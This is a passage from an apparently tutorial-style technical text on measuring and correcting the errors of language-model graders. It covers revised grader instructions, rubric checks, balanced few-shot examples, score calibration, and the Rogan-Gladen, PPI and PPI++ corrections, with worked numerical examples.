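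On 85 new tasks, the share of sound changes that the grader passed rose from 0.89 to 0.95, and the share of faulty ones that it caught rose from 0.50 to 0.64, so Youden's *J* rose from 0.39 to 0.59. Only 13 of the changes were faulty, so the grader caught about two more than before. But moving the pass mark under the old instructions didn't help as much, even when Shahidi and colleagues used the test answers to pick the best mark.

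Better instructions can't make up for missing evidence. Without the reference solution, the revised grader caught only 5 of 13 faulty changes in another set. Shahidi and colleagues then showed a second model the same material along with the test outcomes, and it could not explain 12 of the 13 failures. Two teams of engineers also missed most of 25 similar failures, one missing 23 and the other 22. In these cases the grader needs more information, such as a reference answer.

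Revised instructions can also go out of date. Shahidi and colleagues revised another grader, for an agent that speeds up code, using labels that recorded whether engineers had adopted or abandoned each change. On 17 recent changes, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but on 16 from an older version of the agent's workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. Both samples are tiny, but the results suggest that the new instructions suited the agent's current output rather than code changes in general.

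### Testing one criterion at a time

When a grader uses a rubric, its errors may come from a single criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts working with the company Surge AI check each criterion before using it. The expert drafts the criterion, marks a reference answer by hand, and compares that mark with the grader's verdict. If the two differ because the criterion is ambiguous, the expert rewrites it. The expert then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the grader's verdict flips too.

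The second check catches graders that gave the right label for the wrong reason. Suppose a criterion requires a medical answer to recommend emergency care. A grader that passes any fluent answer will agree with the expert on a good reference answer, but it will also pass the same answer after the expert deletes the recommendation.

In one case, a criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader flagged the words "his heart". The expert specified that alliteration meant repeating the initial consonant sounds of stressed syllables, and the grader then judged both versions correctly. Mehta and colleagues also write the correct answer into factual criteria, so the grader doesn't have to recall it, and split up criteria that are too broad to grade reliably.

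Testing a criterion on two versions of one answer takes little expert time, which matters for a data set with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. The test can expose a badly worded criterion, but it can't establish an error rate. The wording also suits the grader that the expert tested, and another model may apply it differently.

### Labeled examples in the prompt

Another option is to put some of the labeled answers into the grader's prompt as examples. This can work with very few labels. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), adding examples from 20 labeled answers raised a grader's alignment with human scores from 0.80 to 0.86 on ten other answers. Ten answers are too few to show that the gain would hold for other answers.

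The mix of verdicts among the examples can matter a great deal. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) put four labeled examples in the prompt of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it grade answers to questions about videos. They changed only the examples and kept the same 200 answers. Two people also marked the answers, and a language model settled their disagreements. By that standard, 56.5% of the answers in one of the two data sets were acceptable.

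| Accepted and rejected examples | Grader's pass rate | False passes | False rejections | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 2 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 2 (other examples) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 0.30 |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 0.18 |

A surplus of accepted examples raised the pass rate to almost 30 points above the human rate, while an equal surplus of rejected examples barely changed it. The accept-heavy prompt raised measured accuracy over the average of the other three prompts by 26.8 points on the full benchmark and by 15.6 points on the second data set. The video model received the same examples when it generated its answers for the full benchmark, so the 200 fixed answers are better evidence of how the examples affected the grader.

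Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader already tended to accept answers, so the accepted examples strengthened that tendency while the rejected ones first had to overcome it. They didn't record the probabilities needed to test this explanation. The evidence for the asymmetry also comes from only one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the accept-heavy set had a different mix of question types. A larger surplus of rejected examples might still lower scores.

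The remedy is to use equal numbers of accepted and rejected examples. Random selection from a trusted set usually won't produce this balance, because many sets contain mostly good answers. Physicians judged 77% of HealthBench's criteria met, so four verdicts drawn at random would include at least three passes more than 75% of the time. Developers who pick examples to illustrate good work would skew the prompt even further toward passes.

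Balancing the examples corrects the pass rate but does not improve the grader's ability to tell good answers from bad. The *J* values in the table are low throughout, and one of the balanced prompts did no better than the accept-heavy one. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging results over several draws of examples. With a single example in the prompt, measured accuracy on the first data set ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the draw. Here too, the examples may have influenced the answers as well as the grading.

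### Converting scores to the experts' scale

A team can also leave the prompt as it is and convert the grader's scores. *Isotonic regression* learns the conversion from labeled answers on the assumption that a higher grader score should never mean a lower expert score. Among all functions *f* that never decrease, it picks the one that minimizes

Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*s*ᵢ))²,

where *s*ᵢ is the grader's score for answer *i* and *y*ᵢ is the experts' score. Suppose both have scored six answers out of 10.

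| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Experts' score | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Converted score | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The procedure works up from the lowest grader score. The experts scored B above C, which breaks the required order, so both get the average, 4.5. E and F get 8.5 for the same reason. From then on, an answer that the grader scores 3 counts as 4.5. The grader's scores averaged 5.2, but the converted scores average 5.8, the same as the experts' scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends isotonic regression partly because the converted scores always have exactly the same average as the experts' scores on the labeled answers.

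*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) used the method in a study at a South African hospital. Three models scored diagnoses from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted the conversion to 330 scores from panels of specialists. Those scores covered 300 cases, and the researchers had chosen more than half of these because models and ward doctors disagreed about them. A conversion fitted to such cases may not suit routine ones, although the researchers report that their results held in both the disputed cases and a more representative subset.

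With few labels, each step of a scale fitted by isotonic regression depends on only a handful of answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) found that this method overfitted when the scores took few distinct values. Its most robust default was *Platt scaling*, which converts a score *s* into a probability that the answer is right, 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + *bs*)), and requires estimating only *a* and *b*. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), simple conversions fitted to between 20 and 320 labels consistently matched human ratings better than the raw verdicts did.

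This kind of conversion is more useful for reporting scores than for training. Isotonic regression can create ties but never puts a lower-scored answer above a higher-scored one, so if the grader scores the worse of two answers to a question higher, the conversion can't reverse their order. In group relative policy optimization, adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number has no effect, because the method standardizes the scores for each question.

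The conversion can change the order only if it uses something besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes a version that predicts the experts' score from the grader's score and the answer's length, then applies isotonic regression to the prediction. Including length made the rankings more accurate, because graders often favor long answers regardless of quality.

### Calibration within groups

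A grader is *calibrated* if, for example, it is right in 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence. A grader can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on every kind of answer. Suppose a grader compares 200 pairs of answers and is always 70% confident that the first answer is better. People prefer the first answer in 140 pairs, exactly 70%. But they prefer it in only 50 of the 100 pairs where it comes from the grader's own model family, and in 90 of the other 100. No adjustment based on the score alone can fix this, because all 200 scores are the same.

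*Multicalibration* requires confidence to be accurate within many groups at once. Let *Y* be 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and let *f* be the grader's confidence in that answer. For every group *g* and every band of confidence *I*, such as 0.6 to 0.8, the condition is

|E[(*Y* − *f*) · 1(pair in *g*, *f* in *I*)]| ≤ *ατ*(*g*).

The indicator 1(…) equals one for pairs in that group and band and zero otherwise. The tolerance is *α*, and *τ*(*g*) adjusts it for the group's size and the grader's uncertainty. In the example, a multicalibrated grader would report 50% for the first group and 90% for the second.

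CaLLM, a method introduced in *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), looks for such groups automatically. It takes the grader's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ, and searches for combinations where the confidence is systematically wrong. In tests on five sets of human preferences, it reduced calibration errors linked to the order of the answers by a median of about 64%, those linked to length by about 60%, and those linked to the model family that wrote the answers by about 46%. Platt scaling, fitted to the same labels, left larger errors in all 14 comparisons. CaLLM also raised accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average, so some of its corrections reversed wrong choices.

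If a developer already suspects a bias, telling CaLLM which pairs it may affect helps. Doing so reduced the length-related error by a further 32% on average. Without this information, CaLLM can correct only errors whose pattern is visible in the numerical summary.

Multicalibration needs more labels than most trusted sets contain. The five data sets had between 709 and 73,900 comparisons. The remaining error related to answer order was 2.8% on the largest and 13.4% on the smallest, though part of that gap is sampling noise in the measure. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups. Under the condition above, the permitted average error for a group with 1% of the pairs is about ten times as large as for the whole set. Nearly all the labels record which of two answers a person preferred, not whether an expert judged an answer correct.

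### Why the grader's own comparisons are not enough

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that a grader's bias can't be found from its verdicts alone. Doing so would be cheaper than collecting expert labels, since a grader can compare thousands of pairs at little cost. A team might try it by fitting a statistical model with one term for the quality of each answer and another for the grader's bias toward elaborate answers, then removing the second term, but this can't work without further information.

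In their model, the log-odds that the grader prefers answer *a* to answer *b* are

*θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*,

where *θ* is an answer's quality, *x* is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse, *c* is the strength of the grader's preference for elaborate answers, and *κ* is its preference for whichever answer comes first. Now add any number *δ* to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract it from *c*:

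(*θ*ₐ + *δx*ₐ) − (*θ*ᵦ + *δx*ᵦ) + (*c* − *δ*)(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*
= *θ*ₐ − *θ*ᵦ + *c*(*x*ₐ − *x*ᵦ) + *κ*.

The *δ* cancels, so every predicted verdict stays the same. If a grader with no preference for order picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1. That could mean the answers are equally good and *c* is 1, the elaborate answer is better by 1 and the grader is unbiased (*c* is 0), or the elaborate answer is worse by 1 and *c* is 2. The preference for the first answer doesn't have this problem, because a team can show the same pair in both orders.

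More comparisons don't help to determine *c*. Xu and colleagues tested 48 sets of real verdicts and found that every value of *c* fitted equally well once the quality estimates had adjusted, even with 26 times as many comparisons. They note that the mathematics is familiar from other fields, such as psychometrics. Software will still return a "debiased" score, because the fitting procedure adds an assumption, usually that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones.

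Whether that assumption helps depends on the task. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which elaboration was unrelated to quality, and the task was to find the five best. For five inexpensive graders with a clear bias, the correction raised the share of the best answers found by 0.20 to 0.32. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries where longer ones tend to be better, the correction lowered that share from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between quality and elaboration passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

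A team can use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply a correction. Xu and colleagues propose a *trusted-anchor gate*, in which the team collects reliable verdicts on a few pairs and applies the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. They tested this with five graders and 60 sets of answers, redrawing the trusted pairs 100 times per set. The gate let a harmful correction through in 2 of 6,000 trials with five trusted pairs, and in none with ten or more. Because the trials reuse the same 60 sets, the 95% upper limit on the share of sets with such a mistake is still 6%.

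The gate is better at preventing harm than at finding improvements. Where the correction would have helped, the gate applied it in only 34% of trials with ten trusted pairs and 59% with 40. With 40 pairs, the graders found 76% of the best answers on average, compared with about 61% without correction and 85% with the correction always on.

Xu and colleagues allow the trusted verdicts to come from a stronger model instead of people. This saves money, but the correction could fail if the stronger model is also biased toward elaborate answers. They saw this problem with Nectar, a data set ranked by GPT-4, where the correction appeared to do harm partly because GPT-4 itself ranks detailed answers higher.

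A team that controls how the answers are written can instead produce a terse and an elaborate version of the same content and have the grader compare them. The two quality terms cancel, leaving only *c* and the order effect, and in Xu and colleagues' tests these comparisons did determine *c*. No expert has to judge which answer is better, but someone still has to make sure that the elaboration adds nothing of value. In a medical answer, an extra sentence about side effects may be padding or may be the most useful part, and it takes expert knowledge to tell which.

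## Correcting an average score with a small labeled sample

A team can report a sound average from a flawed grader if experts label a small sample of the answers. Many researchers skip this step. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes published papers that run significance tests directly on a grader's raw scores and justify this by citing the grader's high agreement with people.

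High agreement doesn't justify this. Suppose two models each answer 10,000 questions and get half right, but the grader is slightly stricter with the second model's style, so it passes 60% of the first model's answers and 57% of the second's. A standard test would put the gap at more than four standard errors, although the models are equally good. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of such false findings peaked at "almost perfect" agreement for many measures of agreement on numeric scores. This is probably because a small bias is easier to detect when there is less random noise.

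### The bias of a raw pass rate

The pass rate of 0.3 + 0.6*x* in the first worked example is a special case. If *θ* is the share of a model's answers that are right, the expected pass rate for any grader is

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity)(1 − *θ*) = *Jθ* + (1 − specificity).

Subtracting *θ* gives the bias:

*p* − *θ* = (1 − specificity) − (1 − *J*)*θ*.

The bias is positive for a weak model, falls steadily as the model improves, and turns negative once *θ* exceeds (1 − specificity)/(1 − *J*). The grader in the 200-answer example has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so its bias ranges from +30 points for a model that is always wrong to −10 points for one that is always right.

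The crossing point, where the grader's average score equals the model's true accuracy, depends on which error is more common. It is 75% for this lenient grader and 50% for any grader with equal sensitivity and specificity. For a strict grader with the two rates swapped, it would be 25%, so the grader would underestimate the accuracy of every model that is right more than a quarter of the time.

### Inverting the error rates

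Epidemiologists faced the same problem with medical tests. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. It solves the equation above for *θ*:

estimate = (*p* + specificity − 1)/*J*.

Lee and colleagues apply this *Rogan-Gladen estimator* to model graders, measuring sensitivity and specificity on the trusted set. If the example grader passes 60% of new answers, the estimated true pass rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 50%.

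The method assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the new answers as on the trusted set. Only a transfer test can check this assumption. The method allows the share of right answers to differ between the two sets, so a team can choose how many right and wrong answers to label. If the team uses the same error rates for every model, the correction widens the gaps between the models' scores by a factor of 1/*J* but doesn't change the models' ranking.

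Dividing by *J* also magnifies errors. A one-point error in the pass rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the estimate when *J* is 0.6, and a five-point error when *J* is 0.2. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which *J* is high but the result is still imprecise. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 5.3% tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers that to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating the specificity from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. With two false positives instead of one, the estimate would have been −1%.

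An impossible value like this can result from chance or from error rates that don't apply to the new data. In the example, the corrected score would be impossible if the grader passed fewer than 30% of a model's answers, since it should pass 30% even if every answer were wrong.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have few measurements but many machine predictions, in fields such as protein research and astronomy. To estimate an average, it uses a formula that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator:

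estimate = grader's average on the new answers − average of (grader's score − expert's score) on the labeled answers.

In the example, the grader passed 120 of the 200 labeled answers and the experts passed 100, so the average error is 20/200, or 10 percentage points. Subtracting this from 60% gives 50% again. This formula also works for scores on a scale, whereas the Rogan-Gladen formula is for pass-or-fail verdicts. If a grader's average is 7.1 out of 10 and it scored the labeled answers 0.6 higher on average than the experts did, the corrected average is 6.5.

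PPI assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample from the same pool as the rest. This assumption matters because the grader's average error depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a team deliberately labeled 100 right and 100 wrong answers, then tested a model that is right 80% of the time. The grader would pass 78% of the model's answers, and PPI would subtract ten points and report 68%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would be the correct 80%.

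The grader also has to be independent of the labels. If a team has tuned the grader on these 200 answers, the correction will usually be too small.

### Deciding how much weight the grader deserves

Suppose the trusted set is a random sample with the same results as before, but the grader passes 63% of the new answers instead of 60%. The labels alone still give 50%, while PPI gives 53% and Rogan-Gladen 55%.

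We can use the labeled answers to work out roughly how far to adjust the estimate. The grader passed 60% of them and 63% of the rest. Chance easily produces a gap that size in a sample of 200, so the labeled sample probably contains slightly too few good answers. Of the 120 labeled answers that the grader passed, 75% were right, and of the 80 that it rejected, 12.5% were right. A passed answer is therefore 62.5 percentage points more likely to be right than a rejected one, so with three more passes per 100 answers, we would expect just under two more right answers.

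Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, build this reasoning into the estimate with a weight *λ* (lambda):

estimate = experts' average + *λ* × (grader's average on new answers − grader's average on labeled answers).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the grader's two averages have the same expected value when the labeled sample is random. The weight that minimizes the variance is

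*λ* = Cov(*y*, *f*)/[(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)],

where *y* is the expert's verdict, *f* is the grader's, *n* is the number of labeled answers and *N* is the number of new ones. With 200 labels and 10,000 new answers, *λ* is 0.15/(1.02 × 0.24), or about 0.61, and the estimate in this case is 51.8%.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the covariance is *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*. A useless grader has a *J* of zero, so its weight is zero and the estimate is the experts' average. A team has to estimate *λ* from its labels, which works well in large samples but less well in very small ones.

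### When a correction is worse than ignoring the grader

If the grader passes 60% of the 10,000 new answers, all three methods estimate 50%, but with different precision:

- Rogan-Gladen: √{[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *θ*)² × 0.7 × 0.3/100 + *θ*² × 0.9 × 0.1/100]/*J*²} = √(0.000774/0.36), or 4.6 points.
- PPI: √(0.24/10,000 + 0.19/200), or 3.1 points. Here 0.24 is the variance of the grader's verdicts and 0.19 is the variance of its errors.
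- PPI++: √{(0.25/200) × [1 − *ρ*²/(1 + *n*/*N*)]}, or 2.8 points, where *ρ*² is the squared correlation between the grader's and the experts' verdicts, 0.375 here.
- The 200 labels alone: √(0.25/200), or 3.5 points.

The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore less precise than an estimate that ignores all 10,000 of the grader's verdicts. The same formulas show how this comparison changes with the grader and the model under test. Each row assumes 200 randomly chosen labels and 10,000 further verdicts, and standard errors are in percentage points.

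| Sensitivity / specificity | Answers that are right | Labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 50% | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 50% | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 90% | 2.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 50% | 3.5 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Rogan-Gladen does badly because it uses the trusted set only to estimate the grader's error rates and makes no use of how many of the labeled answers were right. PPI uses that count, but it gives the grader full weight even when the grader's verdicts are mostly noise. PPI does worse than the labels alone whenever the grader's errors vary more than the experts' verdicts do. That can happen with a decent grader if nearly all the answers are right, as in the 90% row, because the experts' verdicts then hardly vary.

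Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats using the labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of graded answers and equal sensitivity and specificity. Both must be above about 0.85 for a model that is right half the time. By the same formula, they must be above about 0.93 for a model that is right 90% of the time.

A correction can also be worse than the raw score. At a true pass rate of 75%, the example grader's raw pass rate happens to be right, so any correction only adds noise. Fiedler cites a 2003 result from epidemiology, by Greiner, that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. But a team can't know without labels that its raw score is accurate.

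Arawjo suggests that a grader is worth using in a correction if its *ρ*² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The example grader's *ρ*² is 0.375, slightly below the 0.4 threshold, but using it with PPI++ still cuts the standard error by a fifth.

### Simulations and real data

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which experts had labeled 20, 100 or 200. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity ranged from 0.6 to 0.8. They ran each combination 1,000 times and counted how often a 90% interval contained the true rate.

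Intervals based on the raw pass rate contained the true pass rate far too rarely, except where the grader's false passes and false fails canceled out. The corrected intervals had roughly the right coverage but very different widths. Those from PPI++ were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from PPI. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With 20 labels, there may be only about three right answers from which to estimate sensitivity, and Rogan-Gladen then divides by *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which depends on that estimate.

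The simulated data met all the methods' assumptions, so Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. They took three pairs of models, each with 414 to 494 votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which response people had preferred. Both were weak graders for this task, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46. Each of the 1,000 repetitions used a random tenth of the votes as the labeled sample.

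| Method | How often 90% intervals contained the true win rate | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 0.27–0.30 |

An interval at least 0.76 wide gives almost no information about a win rate. PPI++ does much better, but there is no comparison with using the labels alone. A tenth of the votes is 41 to 49 labels, for which the usual formula gives a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide. By that standard, these graders added nothing to the human votes, and PPI++ was useful because it kept them from doing much damage.

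Results were more encouraging on *R-Judge*, a collection of AI agents' action records labeled for safety. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which introduces a software library for these methods, reports that the grader's average was off by about 13 points. The corrected 90% intervals still contained the true average as often as they should, and they were 16% to 20% narrower than intervals from the labels alone. The narrowest intervals came from a version of PPI++ that corrected each application domain separately.

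### Why PPI++ is hard to beat

Chen and colleagues explain their results by treating expert labels as missing data. Every answer has a grader's verdict, but most have no expert label. If the team chose the labeled answers at random, the labels are *missing completely at random*, meaning that whether an answer has a label is unrelated to its quality or to the grader's verdict. Established statistical theory for this situation gives the lowest variance that an estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions.

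The method that reaches this limit replaces each missing label with its expected value given the grader's verdict. In the example, a pass counts as 0.75 of a right answer and a rejection as 0.125, so 6,000 passes and 4,000 rejections add up to 5,000 right answers out of 10,000, or 50%. The method then subtracts these expected values from the experts' verdicts on the labeled sample and adds the average difference to the estimate. Here that average is zero.

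For pass-or-fail verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best *λ* has the same large-sample variance as this optimal method. PPI's variance is higher and Rogan-Gladen's is higher still, unless the grader is perfect. In a lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, they say more cautiously that the PPI approach is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

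Their variance formulas also imply that, in large samples, PPI++ is as precise as a weighted average of the Rogan-Gladen estimate and the experts' own pass rate, with the more precise of the two getting more weight. In the 200-answer example, the Rogan-Gladen estimate gets 37% of the weight and the experts' pass rate gets 63%. A poor grader makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate so imprecise that its weight falls almost to zero.

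With scores on a scale, PPI++ is no longer always the best choice, because it assumes that each extra point from the grader corresponds to the same increase on the experts' scale, which may be wrong. Chen and colleagues simulated a grader that gave scores of 1, 2 or 3, where the average true quality of the answers was 1 for the lowest score, 2 for the middle one and anywhere from 3 to 9 for the highest. All the corrected methods kept roughly the right coverage, but as the top group's average quality rose, the narrowest intervals came from estimating the average quality separately for each score or fitting a flexible curve.

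### Intervals that include both sources of uncertainty

A corrected average is uncertain because the new answers are a sample and because the size of the correction is itself an estimate. The 95% interval for PPI includes both:

estimate ± 1.96√[Var(*f* − *y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*].

In the example, this gives an interval of 44% to 56%. If the team treated the ten-point correction as exact, it would leave out the term for the labeled sample and report 49% to 51%. That term accounts for about 98% of the variance, so grading a million more answers with the automated grader would hardly narrow the correct interval.

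Lee and colleagues' interval for Rogan-Gladen likewise combines the uncertainty in the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. It also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate, so that the estimate isn't zero when a small sample contains no errors. They tested it with the same 0.9/0.7 grader, 1,000 new answers and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions, about 95% of the intervals contained the true rate, whatever that rate was. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

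They also show how to narrow the interval by dividing the labels unevenly between right and wrong answers. For example, if the example grader passes 84% of a model's answers, their formula recommends labeling about three right answers for every wrong one, because the grader's errors on right answers matter most at that pass rate. This works for Rogan-Gladen but violates PPI's assumption of random sampling.

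When there is no simple formula for the interval, a team can use the *bootstrap*. They resample the labeled examples at random, with repeats allowed, do the same for the new answers, and recalculate the corrected average. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fiedler resamples the two sets separately so that the interval includes both kinds of uncertainty. When two models have answered the same questions, he keeps their answers to each question together, because a hard question tends to lower both scores.

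### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

Another method, *maximum likelihood*, chooses the values of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed verdicts most probable. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it is as precise as PPI++ in large samples, but with few labels it can produce implausible error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) therefore limit the search in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. For each error rate, they calculate a range that has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels, and consider only values inside these ranges. For the example grader, that would keep sensitivity between about 0.86 and 0.93 and specificity between about 0.64 and 0.75. The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it if the true error rates lie outside them.

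On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe responses, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is a reduction of about 5% in the typical error. Estimating separate error rates for the grader's more and less confident answers reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate. The limits add no new information about the grader, so the smaller gain is more plausible on a new task than the larger one.

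### What a corrected average leaves unchanged

These methods correct the average score but leave every individual verdict unchanged. In the example, about 1,500 of the 6,000 answers that the grader passes are wrong, and about 500 of the 4,000 that it rejects are right. The corrected average accounts for these errors without identifying which verdicts are wrong, so a user can't rely on it to judge whether a particular answer is safe to follow.

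The correction also doesn't help with training rewards. If a team applied it to each answer, PPI would subtract 0.1 from every reward, so a pass would become 0.9 and a rejection −0.1. Rogan-Gladen would turn a pass into 1.17 and a rejection into −0.5. The averages would then be correct, but all the passed answers would still share one reward and all the rejected answers another. Group relative policy optimization is unaffected by such rescaling, so it would make the same updates as with the raw verdicts.

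## How many expert labels a grader can save

With 200 expert labels and an unlimited supply of graded answers, the example grader lets PPI++ estimate a model's pass rate as precisely as 320 labels would on their own. That figure of 320 is the *effective sample size*. In general, PPI++ multiplies the value of each label by

1/(1 − *r*²),

where *r* is the correlation between the grader's verdict and the expert label (the *ρ* of the previous section). The example grader's *r*² is 0.375, so the factor is 1/0.625, or 1.6.

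The factor rises slowly at first. A correlation of 0.5 makes each label worth 1.33 labels. Doubling its value takes a correlation of 0.71, and a tenfold gain takes 0.95. Adding more graded answers soon stops helping. Arawjo gives the effective sample size for a limited supply as

*n*/[1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*)],

where *n* is the number of labels and *N* is the number of graded answers, including the labeled ones. In the example, grading 1,000 answers makes the 200 labels worth 286, and grading 10,000 makes them worth 316.

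### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of expert labels needed for a given precision. "No more accurate" means that the grader's verdicts match the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right. The theorem covers pass-or-fail verdicts and a random labeled sample, and it applies to every unbiased estimate that uses only the verdicts and the labels.

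The proof has two parts. The first shows that no such estimate has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so no method can gain more than 1/(1 − *r*²). The second limits *r*². Replace each verdict with the probability that an answer with that verdict is right, which is 0.75 for a pass and 0.125 for a rejection in the example. Let *S* be the average probability this gives to the truth, and *θ* the share of the model's answers that are right. Then

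*r*² = 1 − (1 − *S*)/[2*θ*(1 − *θ*)].

Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader is no more accurate than the model, *S* is at most *θ*. Substituting *θ* for *S* gives *r*² ≤ 1 − 1/(2*θ*), so the factor is at most 2*θ*, which can't exceed 2. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6.

A good model makes few mistakes, and a grader that makes just as many can't reliably identify them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the grader gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, the grader catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and it reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of 1.8. In the worst case, it passes all 1,000 answers and saves no labels.

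The same grader therefore saves fewer labels as models improve. The table gives the factor for three graders, assuming unlimited graded answers.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Model right 50% of the time | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The theorem applies to the last two columns, where none of the graders is more accurate than the model.

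Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by using one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The factor by which the grader multiplied the value of expert labels stayed below 2, except when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts gave a factor close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5% less accurate, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5.

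### Graders with a reference answer or a rubric

In the MMLU experiment, grading was as hard as taking the exam because the grader had to answer the questions itself. Grading with a reference answer or a rubric is easier, and the grader may well be more accurate than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues accept that larger savings are possible then. If the grader makes at least a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the model, their limit on how many labels each expert label can be worth becomes 2/*ε*. A grader with a quarter of the model's error rate could in principle make each label worth up to eight.

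The medical studies described earlier suggest smaller gains in practice. In LiveMedBench, GPT-4.1's scores had a correlation with physicians' scores of 0.54 with the criteria and 0.26 without them, which implies factors of about 1.4 and 1.1. For single criteria in HealthBench, where physicians often disagreed, GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 implies a factor of about 1.2 if it passed as many criteria as the physicians did. On the Japanese version, where the authors had settled the disagreements, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2 for the best grader.

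A rubric can thus improve a grader enough that it no longer meets the theorem's condition, without raising the savings far above the theorem's limit. Large savings require both a grader much more accurate than the model and expert labels consistent enough for a grader to predict.

### Very small samples

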